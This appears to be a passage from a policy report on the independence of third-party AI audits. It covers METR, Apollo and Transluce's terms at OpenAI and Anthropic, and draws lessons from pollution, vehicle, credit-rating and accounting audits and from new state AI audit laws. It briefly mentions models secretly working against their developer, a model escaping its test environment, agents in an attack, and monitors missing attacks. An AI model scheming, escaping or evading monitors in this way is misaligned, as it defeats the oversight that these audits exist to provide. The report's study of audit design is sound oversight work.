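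| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams; not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | CNA |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | CNA |
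| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models secretly work against the company | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of models, for six weeks from early December | Its own report, but with redactions and no results on internal-only models | Transluce |
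| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of its monitoring has only preliminary agreement | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Mowshowitz; Boise State Public Radio |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | ITPro |

Accenture's work at Anthropic was still at an early stage in October, and Accenture had less access and weaker publication rights than METR. Anthropic was also talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

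None of the OpenAI agreements clearly provides what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

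Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an engineer who wanted to report something in confidence would reveal themselves to the company. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

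Transluce's agreement has a bigger gap, because at least one of the models it covers will be internal-only, and Transluce can't publish any results about that model. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. If Transluce found the same behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell only OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee receives the unredacted report and hears disputes over access and redactions. It is separate from OpenAI's executives, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company.

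### Wide access with heavy redactions

Anthropic gave METR much more time than OpenAI gave it for the Hugging Face investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It also held about 15 interviews there. The staff time comes to almost 140 working days, compared with 18 on site at OpenAI.

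METR reported in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers therefore could not check much of the reasoning behind the estimate. Most of this work came before Anthropic announced its new terms, so it is an imperfect test of them.

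The public still learned something from METR's access that it couldn't have learned from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report saying that AI made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was accurate, but outsiders couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

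### Where to draw the line on changes

Developers have good reasons for some limits on auditors' access and publication. Criminals could use a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment. A competitor could learn from how much computing power a developer used in training. Auditors also make mistakes, and the company's engineers are often the most likely to notice them.

Outside review suggests that developers don't always abuse redactions. METR (2025) read the full version of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) had the full text of a later report and assessed its redactions against four criteria. These judgments aren't completely independent, because METR needs Anthropic's goodwill, but a reviewer who has read the hidden passages can judge the redactions far better than one who hasn't.

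One simple proposed rule would let a developer correct facts and ask for security redactions, but not alter the auditor's conclusions. Under this rule, OpenAI could remove working attack instructions from a report, but could not change "the safeguards failed" to "the safeguards need improvement". The rule would also forbid Transluce's restriction on internal-only models, because it blocks conclusions altogether.

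OpenAI's limit on quotations from its agents is a harder case because it protected intellectual property, not security. A strict version of the rule would ban such limits, and developers might then refuse to share the transcripts at all. A more workable version would let developers redact trade secrets but make them justify each redaction. The auditor could then say whether the missing material affected its conclusions.

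A developer's influence over the emphasis of an audit report is difficult to police because it can change what readers take away without changing any fact or, strictly speaking, any conclusion. For example, if a monitor misses 40 of 100 attempted attacks, the developer could persuade the auditor to write "the monitor caught most attacks" instead of "the monitor missed 40% of attacks." Both are true. An auditor could guard against this by sending the developer only the factual passages to check and withholding the summary and headline until publication.

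The rule also lets developers remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Anthropic left METR's main estimate intact but redacted much of the evidence for it. An independent reviewer with security clearance and no ties to the developer could read the full report and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Transluce's arrangement with the OpenAI Foundation committee provides some of this review, but an outside reviewer would be more credible.

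The rule also doesn't help when the developer excludes a question from the audit. METR could write freely about OpenAI's planned fixes only if OpenAI let it examine them. An auditor needs some say in the audit's scope, or at least the right to publish a list of what it asked to examine and what the company refused.

### Recording disputes and giving several evaluators the same access

Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its findings. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers accept private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

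A record is most useful if it includes a date and a reason for each request. Readers learn very little from "OpenAI redacted some information", but they could judge how cautious to be from a statement such as "OpenAI removed three of our five main results on 2 December, citing trade secrets", which wouldn't reveal the results. The auditor still can't say whether the hidden results were alarming or reassuring, so a record works best alongside a reviewer who can read the full text. Disputes also need a deadline, because a company could otherwise prolong one until it had released the model.

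Giving several evaluators the same access would make each one less dependent on the developer. If two evaluators each have an independent 60% chance of finding a fault, at least one will find it 84% of the time. A developer would also find it harder to punish one evaluator for a harsh report if another had reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study different questions, so together they examine more issues, but few questions get a second opinion. Monitoring may be an exception, because Apollo is assessing whether OpenAI would detect a disloyal model's reasoning, and METR hopes to test the monitors.

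More evaluators mean more places from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Transluce will work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, which reduces this risk but also lets OpenAI see what Transluce is doing.

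METR appears to pass the test in the researchers' letter of September 2026, that an auditor have no other significant business with the developer. Yet METR wrote that its need for good relationships had affected how it drafted a report. A ban on business ties would therefore need to come with rights to access and publication that the developer can't withdraw after a critical finding.

### Legal protection for testers without a contract

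Independent researchers can test released models without the developer's permission. But finding a weakness often means trying to get around a model's safeguards, which the terms of service may forbid, and the developer could close the researcher's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers commit to doing neither when researchers act in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

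Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because that isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

A legal safe harbour should protect a researcher who gets a model to attack a computer they own, but not one who lets it attack a hospital. Someone other than the developer would have to decide who acted in good faith, or a company could call its critics malicious.

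Even a generous safe harbour would cover only models the public can use. It would not have let anyone test the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack, and it would not protect an employee like Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI is about what he told an evaluator. Employees would need separate whistleblower protection, including the right to speak to an auditor without first telling their employer.

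## Evidence on auditor conflicts from other industries

METR admitted that its relationship with OpenAI affected how it drafted a report, but nobody can say by how much. Measuring the effect would require knowing what an independent auditor would have written. In a few other industries, researchers have approximated this comparison by repeating auditors' measurements or by comparing thousands of auditors who do the same job. The best of these studies took place in Gujarat, a state in western India, where researchers randomly selected which factories could choose their own auditors.

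### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The state regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

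*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants. The other plants kept the old system. The researchers made four changes, each of which would have been easy to get around on its own.

| Change | How it worked | Why it might fail alone |
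|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use the auditor it drew | If the fee is too low, the auditor still skips the measurements |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever it reported | Plants can still shop for a lenient auditor or pay it on the side |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, without warning and typically ten days later | An auditor that plants choose still profits from a reputation for leniency |
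| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000 | Nobody can measure accuracy without back-checks |

Each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check. If the colleges chose readings independently, an auditor that falsified ten of them had an 89% chance that at least one would be checked.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also measured pollution at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Just under the limit were 73% of the auditors' dust readings, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reforms cut that share by 23 percentage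 points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore didn't come just from recruiting better auditors. These auditors could be much more honest when they had an incentive to be, which also counts against the view that auditors can't be impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Duflo and colleagues trace that view to earlier work by psychologists.

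About six months after the last audit visits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. Limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

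The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small breach, but it ordered or threatened one of these penalties in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit.

The trial had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so every reformed plant got all of them, and the results don't show which ones made auditors more honest. Two comparisons that weren't randomised give some hints. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system. A regulator that copied only the back-checks might get most of the benefit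 or very little.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Most of the plants were textile factories. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, so reforming audits alone would miss some polluters.

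### Competition between vehicle testers

Unlike in most services, competition in auditing can lower quality, because the paying customer may want a lenient audit. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and sets the price, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere during the years studied. Garages therefore can't compete on the price of the test, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. A garage also earns much more from repairs over the years than from the test, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year.

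*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after controlling for the car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. This increase is small, but because only 7% of cars failed, it is equivalent to about one in 80 failing cars passing instead. The first competitor seemed to have about three times the average effect.

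Garages in a cluster might differ from isolated ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours. Competition affected results for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect for newer cars, which were harder to pass fraudulently because the rules let fewer of their self-checks be incomplete. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. These patterns make leniency the most likely explanation, but Bennett and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove causation because garages choose where to open.

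The mechanics mostly earned hourly wages, and undercover investigations had found few bribes, so they had little to gain personally from leniency, which seems to have been a policy of the business. State supervision didn't eliminate the leniency, even though in 2010 New York inspected every facility at least once, sometimes undercover, and suspended or revoked 175 licences. The leniency might have been far worse without this supervision.

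A stricter standard can also fail to change the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of emissions results dropped abruptly at the pass mark. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay the rating agencies. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

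*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This rise saved the issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

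Moody's had rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings. In the published version of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) also found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a higher rating.

But a higher rating can also be more accurate, if S&P had been too strict before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. One possible reason is that paying clients share more information. Both studies found that payment changed the ratings, but they reached different conclusions about whether this harmed investors.

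Later comparisons don't clearly favour either issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and at best equally accurate. Investors who already own a bond also benefit from a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that investor-paid ratings favour the investment positions of the agency's clients, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Making insurers or customers pay for AI audits would likewise replace one conflict of interest with another.

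### Mortgage ratings before 2008

The case against having issuers pay for ratings is stronger for the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A few banks brought the agencies a great deal of business, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. The official US inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

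That figure doesn't measure the conflict of interest, because house prices fell much further than most people expected and even an honest agency would have made mistakes. A comparison within one agency is more informative. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the team that rated complex debt securities for clients with the team that monitored the ratings afterwards, which was further from the business. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

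Investors seem to have suspected that rating agencies favoured big clients. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that during the boom, buyers demanded higher returns on securities from large issuers than on similarly rated ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities later lost more of their value. Competition may have made the problem worse, as it did among New York garages. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market.

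Critics think payment by issuers influences credit rating agencies more than the fear of penalties or a lost reputation, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US government and several states over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in 2017. In the opinion article *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that such penalties came about a decade too late and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

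### Who inspects a factory

Many clothing and electronics brands require their suppliers to pass audits of safety, wages and working hours. Sometimes the brand pays the auditor and sometimes the factory does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

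The researchers didn't decide who paid, so some of the difference might be because better-run factories are more willing to pay for an audit. But the results on training and experience suggest that payment is only part of the problem. A poorly trained auditor may fail to notice false time sheets no matter who pays.

Some leniency has nothing to do with clients. Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found that food-safety inspectors cite fewer violations as their working day goes on. A study that compared only morning and afternoon reports could mistake fatigue for a conflict of interest.

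### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in a network of partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could easily have survived without Enron, but the Houston partners who ran the account had much more to lose. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's practices, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from any role in its audit. Anthropic would likewise provide only a tiny share of the revenue of its evaluator Accenture, which was Andersen's consulting arm until 2000. Andersen's experience suggests that a small share of revenue is weak protection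 if the auditor's manager for the client's account can overrule its experts.

Andersen also shows how much damage a loss of reputation can do. The firm destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared. This risk evidently hadn't deterred the Houston partners, perhaps because they thought they were unlikely to be caught. Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left. By his account, the auditor of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, was fined just $745,000.

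### What the 2002 reforms changed

Congress responded to Enron and a similar scandal at WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but the auditor is now hired by a committee of independent directors rather than by the managers whose figures it checks. The law bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects auditors and can fine them or ban them from auditing public companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years.

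Before the law passed, the evidence that consulting fees made auditors lenient was mixed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than 1,000 US companies in financial distress. An auditor that doubts a company will survive the next year must say so in its report, which the company usually dislikes. Auditors that earned more from other services were no less likely to give this warning. The researchers concluded that fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighed the fees. They tested only this kind of report, where a mistake soon becomes obvious, so their findings may not apply to hidden debts at a company that looks healthy.

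The evidence that inspections improve audits is stronger. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may have stricter auditors anyway, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

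Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) reached a similar conclusion from share prices. Companies came under the inspection regime at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Once a company came under the regime, its share price reacted more strongly to unexpected profits, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. But investors may have been responding to the promise of inspection rather than to any actual improvement.

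Inspection also drove out weak auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law, and that they were of lower quality than those that stayed. That was good for investors, but AI has so few auditors that losing even two or three could leave nobody to study some questions.

Many audits still fall short after two decades of inspections. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. The PCAOB picks many audits because they are risky, so the average audit is probably better. Missing evidence also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

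Inspectors have conflicts of interest as well. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired several people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. Checking a sample of an auditor's work does little good if the auditor knows in advance which files the inspectors will check.

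### Does changing auditors help?

Congress did not require companies to rotate their audit firms, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of it. The argument for rotation is that a new auditor has no friendships to protect or past mistakes to hide. The factory audits support this: auditors who had already visited a factory reported fewer violations there.

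Evidence from company accounts is less encouraging. Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firm every nine years. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked more hours than usual, yet the quality of companies' reported profits was lower in the first three years than later. This may be because an auditor can need years to understand how a large company records its revenue, whereas a new inspector can see a blocked fire exit on the first day.

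Rotation also doesn't stop the next auditor from wanting to please the client. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant, and the firms still falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. A plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need a long time to learn about a client, a regulator could assign them for several years at a time.

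### The PIP breast implants

A government licence doesn't guarantee that a private auditor will check the right things. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for about a decade. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. To sell them in the European Union, the company needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private certifier that a government has authorised. PIP chose and paid a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

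TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. PIP's founder later told police that his staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

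TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check the company's design documents and quality system, not the product. The EU court partly agreed, ruling that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must act if it sees evidence that a product may not meet the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

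No one has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. A certifier paid from a central pool could have made the same eight visits and also found nothing wrong. PIP's purchase records might have revealed that it was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold, but the certifier wasn't required to read them. EU law now requires certifiers to make surprise visits to device makers at least once every five years.

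An undercover investigation provides better evidence of audit shopping. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as one that had been recalled. They found a notified body, or certifier, prepared to approve it. One investigation can't show how common this was, but a single lenient certifier is enough to let a dangerous product into the whole EU market.

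### Measuring whether an AI audit is right

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because everyone agreed on what to measure and what the limit was. AI has few such settled standards. An auditor's judgment of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon depends on which tasks the auditor chooses and how skilfully it prompts the model. If a back-check finds more danger, the first team may have been lenient, or the second may have been more skilled. Paying auditors to agree with the back-check, as Gujarat did, could encourage them to guess what the other team will say.

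AI models also change faster than factories. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A typical back-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit. An AI developer might change a model's safeguards in that time, so back-checkers would have to test a saved copy of the version the auditor tested.

Regulators might test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For example, a regulator could hide 20 transcripts of simulated sabotage among the thousands an auditor reviews. An auditor that reported only five would be either careless or lenient, and its other findings would deserve less trust. The test would work only if the planted transcripts looked real, because an auditor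 that recognised them could report them and stay silent about genuine faults.

A second auditor can recheck other parts of an AI audit as easily as chimney dust, such as whether a safety committee approved the version on sale, when testing ended, or how much computing power a training run used. These facts could also expose a false claim about something harder to measure, much as purchase records could have exposed PIP. But the second auditor would need the developer's original records, which AI auditors rarely see in full today.

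### Too few clients for a clean experiment

Random assignment would be less effective in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms shared more than 200 plants under the reform. With about seven leading developers and a handful of capable auditors, an auditor would soon meet the same developer again and might hope to sell it other services in the meantime. Random assignment would still prevent developers from picking the most lenient auditor, so it could be worthwhile even with a smaller effect.

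Testing whether such a reform works for AI audits would be hard. Suppose AI auditors gave falsely favourable verdicts 29% of the time and a reform cut this to 6%, as in Gujarat. A trial would need about 40 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If seven developers each had one audit a year, the trial would take more than 11 years, and someone would still have to establish which verdicts were false. A regulator will probably have to adopt reforms without this evidence, or test them on narrower claims that auditors can check many times a year.

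Adding more auditors could make things worse while developers choose their own. The New York results suggest that new auditors would be under the most pressure to please developers. Scholl expects AI auditors in such a market to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost, but he also argues that assigning them at random would remove their reason to invent better tests. Gujarat's accuracy bonus partly addresses that problem, because it rewarded accurate auditors without letting plants choose them. A regulator could similarly give more work to AI auditors who find more of the planted faults.

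Governments could do the most sensitive tests themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes and finds that public bodies tend to be more involved where an industry is concentrated, the potential harm is great, claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants is one example. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to AI models, and that private auditors handle much of the rest under public oversight. It describes how regimes divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement catches more faults. A public body can also rely too heavily on the company it oversees, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

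Honest audits may not change what developers do. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those the regulator was likely to punish, and the rest changed little. A developer that receives an unfavourable audit can still release its model unless a regulator, an insurer or its customers act on the report.

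## Independence rules in AI audit laws and standards

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the safety laws of California and New York. In September, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

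Most of these rules bar the most blatant conflicts of interest, such as fees that depend on the verdict, but they do little to limit how much an auditor depends on one client. Suppose an auditor earns $2.5 million a year, and $1 million of that (40%) comes from a developer that is now hiring it for the third year in a row. The auditor has an obvious reason to keep the developer happy, but few of the current rules would clearly prohibit the contract.

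### The main laws compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody by law; companies that sign the Code agree to outside evaluations, with exceptions |
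| Who chooses and pays | The developer | Left to the parties | Left to the parties; the auditee may pay market rates | Not covered | The developer chooses |
| Barred ties | A "financial interest" in the other party; pay that depends on the result | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; some recent or future jobs | Pay that depends on the result; operational or management dependence | None | The evaluator must be independent |
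| Publication | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The auditor's details and methods, but not its reports | The state's criteria for verifiers | The developer's own safety documents | The full model report goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | A state agency | Nobody | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself |
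| Penalty | Up to $1 million for the developer, then up to $3 million | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General | Loss of official status | Up to $1 million for the developer, then up to $3 million, but not over audits | Up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2028 | January 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

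### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor the developer picks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of whether a developer "substantially complied" with its duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Because the developer writes the framework, a developer with weak safeguards could pass by following them. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes.

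The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but doesn't define the term. The term can't include the audit fee, because the act's next sentence lets the developer pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the act bars any financial interest other than payment for the service.

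Accenture, for example, has a joint business group with Anthropic, which would probably disqualify it from carrying out Anthropic's Illinois audit under McDermott's reading of "financial interest." If the term means only shares or debt, Accenture could do the audit. The act doesn't assign anyone to settle the definition before audits begin.

The ban also seems to cover the auditing organisation but not its staff. The audit report must list everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest. A lead auditor with $2 million of the developer's shares could therefore apparently sign the report after disclosing the holding. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning any shares in the developer.

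The developer has 30 days to publish the report, and it may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies what it removed. It's unclear whether state officials can see the full version. One provision gives them access to the report "with redactions", while another exempts unredacted copies in their possession from public records requests. An earlier Illinois bill would have clearly given the Attorney General the unredacted report, according to *AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo.

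A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least that much, so a developer might save money in the first year by paying the fine. But skipping the audit would look bad, and the next fine could be $3 million. An auditor that softens its report faces no penalty under the act, and nobody has to check its work by repeating a sample of it, which engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

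The act protects safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to state officials, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor as a protected recipient. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who said the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, would get no clear protection for speaking to the auditor.

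OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They may want credible audits, but the bill also let them choose their own auditors.

### California: a registry and a state seal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September. Until then, companies could seek independent tests of their AI, as CIO Dive noted, but no state framework covered the testers.

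Starting in January 2029, the registry law bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must disclose which standards they use and why they think their methods are accurate. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency that runs the registry can remove the auditor after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

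A covered audit is one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This definition could exclude much of the work that matters most for safety. For example, it might not cover Apollo's assessment of whether OpenAI's models secretly work against the company, because OpenAI agreed to the assessment voluntarily and no state law requires it.

AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of the five laws. An auditor can't take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business or employment interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count. It also can't assess a system or control that it helped to build. If Goodfire debugged a developer's training process, it couldn't then do a covered audit of that process.

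The legislature weakened the bill's employment rules before passing it. An earlier version banned auditors from working for an auditee for 12 months after an audit. The final version bans people on the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part, so they could apply to the developer as soon as their work on the audit ends. The 12-month rule for people moving from an auditee to an auditor now covers only those who had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit. These changes make it easier to staff audits in a field with few experts.

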